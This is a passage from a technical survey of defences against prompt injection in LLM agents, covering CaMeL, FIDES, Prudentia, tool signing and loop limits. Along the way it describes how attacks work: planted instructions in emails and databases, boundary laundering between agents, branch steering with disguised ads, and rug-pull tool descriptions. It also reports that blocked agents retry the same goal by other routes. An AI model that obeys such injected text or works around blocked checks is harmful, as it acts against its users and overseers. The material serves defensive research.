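This economic argument is weaker against attackers who don't care about profit, or whose attempts cost almost nothing because a program writes them. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, even p = 0.1% is profitable when G is $50. The developer can then reduce G by limiting what the agent may do, for example by requiring the user's approval for any payment or email to a new address. If the host enforces these limits, they still apply when the model obeys an attacker. Kurakin and colleagues likewise conclude that developers should not rely on training alone.

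## What does isolating untrusted content achieve?

Context isolation lets a host keep an attacker's text out of the context of the model that chooses actions, so it no longer matters whether that model would obey the text. The loosest form has one agent read documents for another, while the strictest requires the acting model to write its whole plan before any document is opened.

The scheduling agent could use the loose form by giving the emails to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context, and asking for a short summary, which keeps the main agent's context short. If the sub-agent has no tools, an instruction in an email can't make it send anything.

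The main agent still reads the sub-agent's summary of the untrusted content. If a stranger's email asks for copies of the user's messages, an accurate summary will mention the request, and a manipulated sub-agent could present it as something the user wants. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) warned in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* against passing one model's output to another, because a model that has read an injection may repeat it, word for word or in a modified form.

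The host can reduce the risk by restricting what the sub-agent may return. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. A malicious file can trick that model into counting it as an invoice, but it can't pass an instruction to the agent. However, the agent also misses everything else in the file. A sub-agent that could return only dates and times, for example, would leave out Dana's remark that she would rather talk by phone.

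### References instead of text

Willison's two-model pattern lets an agent use free text without showing it to the model that can call tools. That privileged model takes the user's request, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and returns only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores its summary as VAR2, and shows VAR2 to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary.

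Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in its protection. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes may be able to make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then follows the correct steps but sends the document to that address instead of Bob's.

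### How CaMeL handles one request

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, to close this gap. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with a harmless request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. Simplified, the program is

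```
message = read_last_email()
address = extract("Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="We meet tomorrow")
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it as `message`, labelled as coming from an untrusted source. For the second line, it calls the quarantined model, which reads the email and must return text in the format of an email address. The interpreter stores the result as `address` and labels it untrusted as well, because it came from `message`. These labels, called capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it.

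Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks a policy, a small function that allows or refuses a tool call. Here the policy allows emails only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings list Bob's address as trusted, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it.

Now suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the user's other messages. The program has no line that forwards them, and the model that wrote the program never reads the email. The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return a different address, so the policy checks the recipient.

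### What the design guarantees

The central guarantee concerns which actions are possible. Let u be the user's request and e the descriptions of the tools. The privileged model produces a program

P = plan(u, e)

and the interpreter runs P on the data d that the tools return. Since P does not depend on d, an attacker who controls some of d can't add a tool call to the program. The attacker can change the values that the program handles and, if it contains a choice such as "if the calendar is full", which branch runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. It holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model's output. Training can't offer this, since a trained model still reads the attacker's text.

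The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It fails if the user pastes in text from a malicious website. CaMeL would not stop a malicious tool description of the kind discussed earlier, because the privileged model reads the descriptions. A poisoned memory would also get through if the host showed it to the privileged model.

Protection against false values depends on accurate labels and on policies that someone has to write and maintain. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the value "no" still depends on the email and reveals something about it, but the interpreter may label it trusted.

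### Results on AgentDojo

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints CaMeL's AgentDojo results for two models. Of 963 attacks on each model, none succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one, in the bank setting, succeeded with o4-mini. The share of user tasks completed varied much more.

| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Office | 53.8% | 81.4% |
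| Slack | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% |

The two models had the same tools and protection, so the gap between them in the travel setting probably reflects how well each could write a working program for data it had not seen.

Others have had less success with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, the agent completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, which keeps the usual agent loop. Some of CaMeL's shortfall may come from the adaptation.

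CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, the largest increase among the defences it compared. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than lightweight defences, and attributed this to writing the program, interpreting it, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model.

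### Six patterns and their trade-offs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place CaMeL among six designs that follow the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results | Most of its flexibility |
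| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of the planned calls | The ability to choose a step based on a result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Get its own document misjudged | Tasks that do not divide up this way |
| Two models | The acting model handles only references | Change the values behind the references | The ability to react to what a document contains |
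| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content of the planned calls | Steps that the program did not foresee |
| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search made from the request | Details of the request that the search left out |

In ten case studies, the researchers found that how much usefulness an agent loses through isolation depends on its job. An email and calendar assistant seldom needs to choose its steps based on what a stranger wrote, so a fixed plan limits it little. A programming agent loses much more because, in the safest design they consider, it sees only a formal description of outside code, with names of at most 30 characters, and none of the explanations or examples that programmers rely on.

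A fixed plan can also be too permissive. If an assistant that tidies files commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them, an injection could still lead it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend combining patterns and building agents for particular applications. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

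### When one protected agent instructs another

Sub-agents bring back the problem of poisoned summaries even if every agent runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three GPT-5.2 agents. An orchestrator gave tasks to one agent that queried a database and another that sent notifications. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside address.

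The attack did not change the programs that the database agent and the orchestrator followed. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the message as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added an email to its plan. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next.

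They also prove that this weakness is general. Suppose agent A can read untrusted data and give tasks to agent B. Some user request will lead A to read the data and then give B an instruction that depends on it, so the data can shape B's plan. If A has no agent below it, the agent above can call A twice and include A's first answer in the second instruction. The proof assumes only that users can make such requests, and it is hard to build a useful system that doesn't allow them.

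The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which that model can refer to but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents and running 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attack success rate, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
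|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. Two older models account for most of the average improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't show what isolation adds there. Isolation may still help GPT-5.5 against adaptive attackers, because control-flow integrity doesn't depend on how persuasive their text is.

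Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for groups of agents. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these two losses averaged 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models seem to lose less because they write better plans, but their total loss is still large.

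### When the next step depends on a document

Suppose the user tells the scheduling agent to do whatever Dana asks for in her email. No model can plan this task without reading the email, and an agent that plans after reading it is no longer isolated from it.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo hides this problem because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require this, and they cover online shopping, work on GitHub and daily life. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first.

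CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that means little when the agent completes no tasks. DRIFT, a defence that starts with a plan but can approve changes to it, completed 30% to 37% of the tasks with those three models, and 0.8% to 3.1% of attacks succeeded. The researchers chose tasks that are hard for fixed plans, and the models are old, so CaMeL's result doesn't predict how it would perform on ordinary work. It does show that good results on AgentDojo don't carry over to this kind of task.

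Planning too early also caused most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw. Sometimes an agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones. The agent above it had written its program in advance, with no step to check for this, so it carried on with the wrong data.

A planner can partly make up for not seeing the data by preparing for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action. With CaMeL, the planner writes a program with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice, and a quarantined model looks at the screen to identify which case applies. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls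 and 4 branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program never ran.

Foerster and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept up to 57% of its performance under this design when a task counted as solved if any of five separate plans worked. A real user would need some way to tell which of the five to trust. With a single plan, the figure was 28%. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. An alternative that hid what the tools returned but called the planner again at every step had similar success but used 29.6 times as many.

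### When false data fits the plan

An agent with a fixed plan can still act on false data. The fake invitation that filled Thursday morning would mislead a CaMeL agent just as it would an ordinary one. The false documents in Salesforce's search tests would probably have misled it too, since the quarantined model would have read them and returned the planted answer as a value.

Policies can catch some false data when it affects a risky action, such as an untrusted address in the recipient field, but they are less useful for checking content. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can't change the recipient, whom the user named, but it can change the email's text. A policy that refused all text from the calendar would make the task impossible.

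False data can also determine which part of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". Their agents had standard steps for dismissing cookie notices, and the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent clicked on it and went to a site the attacker had chosen. Every action was in the plan, so control-flow integrity was intact. Policies are little help here because the same click could close a notice or open a malicious page, depending on what is under the pointer.

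The researchers tried two further checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to verify the first model's observations. Versions of their attacks got past both. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate actions, a trade-off that also applies to classifiers.

### When users approve everything

If a policy can't determine whether an action is safe, CaMeL can prompt the user to decide. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that users may tire of these prompts, and Willison had already predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible.

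Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports that prediction. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

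Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with that check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Even so, a safeguard that fails 19 times out of 20 late in a session adds little to CaMeL's other protections. An attacker who gets a false address into an email would usually need only one approval from a tired user.

CaMeL could ask users for approval less often and at a better time, because it writes its plan before taking any action. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for being unhelpful rather than unsafe, but they evidently read them more closely. Users who approved a CaMeL plan still would not see the values an attacker might change, because the plan contains only names for them, such as `address`.

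### Does a fixed plan limit loops?

A fixed plan blocks one cause of long runs. The attacks that Xu and colleagues tested used text that led the acting model to treat its task as unfinished. CaMeL's privileged model does not read such text while the plan runs, but outside data can still make the plan take a longer branch.

The programming language adds a further restriction. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the Python that CaMeL accepts excludes arbitrary "while" loops, which repeat until some condition changes and may never end. A program can still repeat a step for every item in a list. If it makes s tool calls outside the repeated part and b calls for each of n items, one run makes

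s + n·b

calls. With s = 2, b = 3 and 200 emails, that is 602 calls. The run will end, but outsiders may be able to increase n simply by sending more email.

The host can also create a loop around the program. *ToolFence* describes CaMeL as having the model write a new program after an error. As with LiteRAG's unlimited retries, the agent could keep rewriting a program that always fails unless the host limits the attempts. Retries are also a security risk, since a series of policy failures can leak information, as Garby, Gordon and Sands found. Multi-CaMeL avoids both problems by not retrying, but this means it gives up after a single failure.

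CaMeLoT can prevent some of these failures by checking a program before any tool runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT maps the program's possible paths in advance and searches for any that break the rule. If it finds one, it sends that path to the model, which repairs the program.

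The same method can check that every path reaches an end. But the map doesn't show how many times a loop repeats, so a program that passes could still make thousands of calls. The repairs could also go on indefinitely, so Nikolaou and colleagues cap them with a fixed budget.

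## Can checks on where input came from prevent poisoning?

CaMeL can block an outgoing email because its interpreter has recorded where the recipient's address came from. Such a record, which security researchers call provenance, shows where a piece of content came from and what earlier content went into it.

An agent program can use provenance, the record of where input came from, in three ways. It can show the model a label, such as a warning that another agent wrote a note, without restricting the model's response. It can track the labels and refuse any tool call that depends on untrusted content. Or it can check a signature or stored fingerprint to confirm that a tool or file has not changed since someone approved it. Only the second method can stop an action regardless of the model's output, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

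### Labels that only inform the model

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) found an effect of informative labels while testing something else. In 900 runs, a hostile agent sent tasks to three agent programs, each tested with five models, and tried to get them to install software that would let the attacker in. The attack succeeded in 12% of runs on HERMES, which put a warning above every message from another agent; 24% on OpenClaw, which noted only how the message had arrived; and 45% on Claude Code, which added no label.

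The three programs differ in other ways too, so Han then changed only the label, using HERMES with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Where the attacker's text entered | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Message from another agent | 60% | 0% |
| Tool description | 95% | 0% |
| Stored memory of an earlier attack | 35% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. Han chose the attack and model for which the programs' results had differed most, and the attacker did not adapt to the warnings. Every run was an attack, so the study did not measure how often the warnings would make an agent refuse legitimate work.

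The version without a warning still told the model that the message came from a remote agent, but the attack succeeded 60% of the time. The advice to distrust the message and not follow instructions in it protected the agent. This kind of label therefore has the same weakness as spotlighting, which adaptive attackers defeated, because it works only if the model follows the advice.

A widely repeated figure on labels for stored notes rests on much less evidence. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, reports that a warning about notes from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%, and calls this "a terrible security boundary". The figure comes from the abstract of Argha's conference talk, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*. The abstract mentions "controlled testing" but doesn't name the model, give the number of trials or define contamination, and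 it says some kinds of attack remain unmitigated.

### How FIDES enforces labels

Information-flow control is an old computer security method in which a system labels data, keeps the labels attached as programs use the data, and checks them before any risky action. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

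FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T if the data is trusted and U if an attacker could have written it. The confidentiality label is the set R of people who may read the data. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

integrity(z) = T if x and y are both T, and U otherwise

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

A result is thus only as trusted as its least trusted input, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

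Suppose the user asks the scheduling agent to find a time and email Dana, and the search for Dana's emails also returns the stranger's email. The user's request is trusted, so the context starts as T. The host labels the text of both emails U because outsiders wrote them. In an ordinary agent loop, that text goes into the context, which also becomes U. If the model then follows the stranger's instructions, it proposes emailing the user's other messages to the stranger. The host gives this tool call the context's label, U, and refuses it because its policy allows consequential actions, such as sending email, only if the label is T. A second policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the content, and the stranger is not a permitted reader of Dana's messages.

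The integrity policy would also block a harmless email to Dana proposing Thursday at ten, because the model wrote it after reading the same untrusted text. FIDES therefore keeps such text out of the main model's context where it can. As in Willison's two-model pattern, it stores the text under a name and has a quarantined model extract the times. The main model decides to write to Dana based only on the user's request, so the decision stays trusted even though the message contains untrusted times.

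FIDES's main model picks each step as it goes, rather than following a whole plan fixed in advance as in CaMeL. It can read the stored text in full, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and it then loses access to consequential actions.

### What FIDES could and could not do

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. Without policy checks, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary GPT-4o agent and 21 on FIDES. With checks, they counted none on either. AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. They did not count attacks that only changed the wording of a text, so some answers could still have been wrong.

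The test conditions also helped. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could come from. A company labelling its own data would have to guess which fields an attacker could use.

The table shows how many user tasks the GPT-4o agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
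|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, enforcement cut the ordinary agent's task completion rate from 84% to 42%. With FIDES, the rate under enforcement was eight points higher. The paper also reports a much smaller drop of 6.3 points, but that figure is for the reasoning model o1 with the checks switched off. It measures how much the extra components alone reduce task completion, and for GPT-4o the drop was 23.7 points.

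Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as schedule a payment or update the user's details. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the host then blocks the payment. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 10% or less in the other two settings.

Other failures came from the model, which mixed up the names of stored texts or lost the ability to act because it read something it did not need. A mistake helped in one case, where the user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts but not the descriptions, which were untrusted, so it guessed that a large payment was suspicious without looking further and changed the password. This counted as completing the task and broke no policy.

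### How labels spread until little is trusted

A label can only become more restrictive as an agent reads. If one tool result in ten is untrusted, and the results are independent, the chance that a context is still trusted after 20 results is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem "label explosion". If every piece of data ends up with every label, the labels no longer distinguish anything.

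Summaries make it harder to check where input came from, because the host can't tell which parts of a summary came from the user and which from a stranger's email. The safe choice is to label the whole summary untrusted, including the user's own instructions. Costa and colleagues describe a more permissive approach, which FIDES does not use. In this approach, the system works out which messages influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone.

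*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) applies the strict rule across several agents. The host records every untrusted source that has entered an agent's context and ignores what the agent reports about its own sources. When one agent passes a tool result to another, the second agent's context becomes untrusted too. This would catch the boundary laundering that defeated CaMeL in groups of agents, but it also means one bad document can restrict every agent downstream of it.

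*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how far a better arrangement of agents can contain the spread of labels. The simulation used no language model. It divided each task of 20 tool calls among five agents, marked some calls as returning sensitive data, and measured the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. The label concerned secrecy, but a label for untrusted input spreads by the same rule.

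With four sensitive calls, relaying every message through one orchestrator put the label on about five percentage points more of the calls than the best possible arrangement did. Linking all the agents directly matched the best arrangement, because no message had to pass through an agent that didn't need it. The label also spread less when there were more agents and when only a few of them had the sensitive tools. But n agents with direct links have n(n − 1)/2 connections to monitor, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Even the best arrangement left the label on some harmless calls, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need ways to remove labels.

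*APPA* (2026) offers a partial alternative by keeping a separate label for each branch of an agent's work. An untrusted document then restricts only the branch that read it.

### Releasing content from a label

Security researchers distinguish two kinds of exception to the rules on how labeled data may be used. Endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for some purpose, and declassification lets it reveal selected confidential data.

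FIDES can release data by limiting its form, as with the invoice agent that received only a yes or no about each file. The main model can query the quarantined model about whether an email requests a meeting, and a policy can allow actions based on the answer. In an example from Costa and colleagues, if the answer is yes, the agent extracts the details and creates a calendar event, so a stranger could add a false appointment. Repeated queries also give the attacker more influence, since ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations. The researchers left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results above don't measure its safety.

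They also suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn against relying too heavily on these classifiers. An attacker who gets past the classifier would have a trusted document, so the guarantee would be no stronger than the classifier.

A person can also decide whether the agent should trust a text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES into a system called Prudentia, which gives the main model the policies and lets it request the user's endorsement of a stored text before reading it. If an email lists ten tasks for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

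On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 over all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve harmless requests and stop malicious ones, but few of the testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command. Fewer requests may make users more attentive, but a mistaken endorsement does more damage than a mistaken approval. If one of the ten jobs in the email is an attacker's, a user who endorses the email approves that job too. Prudentia offers no blanket declassification, because whether to reveal something private depends too much on the situation.

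The attacker must also not be able to trigger a release. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, endorsement has no effect if untrusted data led the program to request it. Endorsing a false sentence changes its label but doesn't make it true.

### Signed and pinned tools

FIDES and Prudentia rely on the tools themselves being trustworthy, so they don't defend against malicious tool descriptions. Checking a tool once, at installation, is not enough, because its publisher can change it later. According to *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, the protocol had no built-in way to verify that a tool's definition was unchanged, and the programs using it did not alert users to changes. A server could pass a security review and then replace its tool descriptions with malicious ones, a trick known as a "rug pull".

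A host can prevent a tool from changing after approval by pinning it. When someone approves the tool, the host computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its exact text or code, and refuses any later version with a different hash. But someone then has to approve every update. Alternatively, the publisher can sign each release with a secret key, and the host can accept any release with a valid signature. Updates then arrive automatically, including malicious ones from anyone who controls the key.

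Two proposals build on these checks. *SMCP* (2026) describes a registry that gives agents and tool servers verified identities and records what it checked as a baseline. In *ElephantAgent* (2026), the user approves an initial set of tools and memory sources, and a trusted guard then controls what enters the context. If harmful content gets in anyway, an investigator finds the step at which it entered and restores the last snapshot taken before that step. If the content was a poisoned memory, restoring the snapshot would also remove the notes derived from it and everything legitimate the agent had learned since.

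A valid signature proves who published a tool, but not what the tool does. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built correctly signed tools that did their advertised job while hidden code leaked confidential data. They cite a real precedent, the compression program XZ, whose signed releases contained a hidden backdoor. They also tested Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and internet addresses a tool can reach. In its strongest configuration, it blocked every direct transfer to addresses not on its list but missed every leak through a service the tool was allowed to use. They ran only three trials of each kind, but the limitation is general because the defence checks where data goes, not which data is sent.

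Aun and colleagues' own defence runs each call in a fresh copy of the tool, without trying to judge the tool itself. The copy receives only the data that the call's destination may see, so hidden code has nothing else to leak. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while 5.9% to 74.5% of runs leaked under the alternatives they compared it with. The method protects secrets but does not stop a tool from returning false information to the agent.

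Pinning a tool's description has the same gap. *MCP-38* lists servers that change their code without changing their interface. A pinned description also would not have stopped most of the billing attacks that Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested.

### When a trusted source is wrong

Provenance shows who could have written something, but an honest author can still be mistaken. If Dana's email gives the wrong day, an accurate label will not correct it. A label can also name the right account when someone else is using it. Mail servers can verify the address a message came from, and a host might reasonably trust verified colleagues, but an attacker who has taken over Dana's account would receive the same trust. The companies that Microsoft caught planting memories did not need a stolen account.

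Checks on where input came from also miss an agent's own errors. The Pokémon agent's false goal did not come from an outsider's text, so a label based on the agent's inputs would have marked that goal as trusted.

Labels also offer little protection against attacks that prolong a run. Costa and colleagues list higher running costs among an attacker's possible aims, but policies like theirs restrict only consequential actions. An attack can prolong a run using only searches and reads, which these policies leave unrestricted.

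Refusals can add to the repetition. Han found that models often tried to achieve the same goal another way after the agent program had blocked them. In most of the failed runs that Kolluri and colleagues examined, the agent kept proposing actions that failed the policy check and made no progress. They expected a person to recognise the pattern quickly and stop the run, but this requires someone to be monitoring it.

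## Do step limits, repeat detectors and budgets contain runaway loops?

Any limit that covers the whole loop will eventually stop a runaway, but a limit tight enough to save much money can also cut off ordinary work, and one that counts the wrong thing can fail to stop an expensive run early.

### What the common frameworks count

LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of connected steps, limits the number of "super-steps" in a run. In each super-step, it runs every step that is due next, in parallel if there are several. The default limit is 25, according to LangGraph's JavaScript documentation. A run that exceeds the limit ends with an error.

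A super-step is neither a model call nor a tool call. A forum user, nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, reported a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed within a limit of 50. A reply, based on the framework's source code, explained that each model call takes one super-step and each round of tool calls takes another, however many tools run in that round. Developers can also add their own code before or after each model call, and some of these additions take a super-step too. With b additions before each model call and a after it, N model calls take

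(b + a + 2) · N

super-steps. A limit of 25 therefore allows 12 model calls in a plain agent, but only six in an agent with one addition on each side. The limit is also a poor guide to cost, because a round of 60 searches counts the same as a round of one.

The reply recommends limiting model calls and tool calls separately, which LangChain also supports, and setting the super-step limit much higher as a last resort.

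According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the company's Agents SDK limits the number of turns in a loop. Handing the task to another agent continues the same loop, so agents that keep passing a task to each other still reach the limit.

| Limit | What counts as one unit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, recursion limit | A super-step, which may contain many tool calls | Error |
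| LangChain, model-call limit | A call to the model | Can end the run normally |
| LangChain, tool-call limit | A tool call, even if others run in parallel | Can end the run normally |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, turn limit | A model call and the tool calls it leads to | Error, or a fallback answer if the developer supplies one |

When a run stops with an error at the step limit, the user can lose the work already done. In the forum thread *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer using OpenAI's kit could not retrieve the agent's output or the last tool result after reaching the limit. Retrying produced the same error. With a fallback answer, such as a request to narrow the task, the user learns what happened but does not get the work back.

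A LangGraph program can keep partial results by checking how many steps remain and returning what it has before the step limit triggers an error, as LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* explains. It can also save its state after every super-step and resume later with a higher limit. This helps with long tasks, but if a program resumes automatically after every error, it has no effective limit, as with the misplaced limits described earlier.

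### Limits that end unfinished work

A step count does not show whether an agent was stuck or almost finished. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* explains that graphs often reach the step limit because of an infinite loop, such as two steps that always lead to each other, but that complex graphs may reach it without one.

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the memory system of the same name) measured how often limits ended legitimate work. It examined 142 failed runs by three then-current OpenAI models on five benchmarks. Each run was limited to 20 turns and 20,000 tokens, and the researchers had checked that every task could be solved within those limits. With GPT-4.1, reaching a limit caused 45% of the failures on retail tasks (5 of 11) and 83% on tasks with customer records (5 of 6), though these are very few runs.

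The agents in these runs were mostly doing necessary work inefficiently. In one customer-records task, a tool returned over 200 cases, and the agent then had to copy out such a list as input to a tool that calculates averages. On the retail tasks, agents spent four to seven turns just finding the customer's profile and orders.

Song and colleagues changed the tools so that one call also carried out the likely next step, for example by returning the average along with the cases. Together with their other changes, this reduced the failures caused by limits from five to zero on the retail tasks and from five to two on the customer-records tasks. But on medical tasks, these failures rose from zero to four. Agents had been stopping too early with incomplete records, and when the improved tools led them to collect everything, some ran out of tokens. A developer who makes an agent more thorough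 may therefore have to raise its limits.

### What a repeat detector misses

A detector that recognises useless calls could stop a loop early without restricting useful work. According to Chen, Singh and colleagues, who developed DeLoop, the open-source programming agent OpenHands classifies an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. The host can apply this rule with little computation and without calling another model.

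The rule misses many loops. It would not have caught the server-counting agent in the DeLoop paper, which ran its pointless search only three times. It would also have missed Gemini's moves back and forth between the Wikipedia pages for Bawal and Rewari, because no action came four times in a row. An agent that rewords its search each time, or requests page after page from a compromised document service, never repeats an action, so the rule would miss it too.

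A looser rule could count similar calls as repeats, but it would also stop useful exploration, which probably accounted for many of the near-duplicates in the DeLoop tests.

Even the strict rule can stop legitimate polling, where an agent repeatedly checks whether a task has finished. Suppose an agent starts a software build that takes 30 minutes and checks on it every five. The first four checks all return "running", so the rule fires after 20 minutes although nothing is wrong. The developer could exempt such checks, or provide a tool that waits and returns only when the build is done. Attackers could exploit an exemption, because the customer in the *OverServe* study used this kind of status check to prolong a run. A waiting tool avoids this problem if it has a time limit.

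### Four controls before the next call

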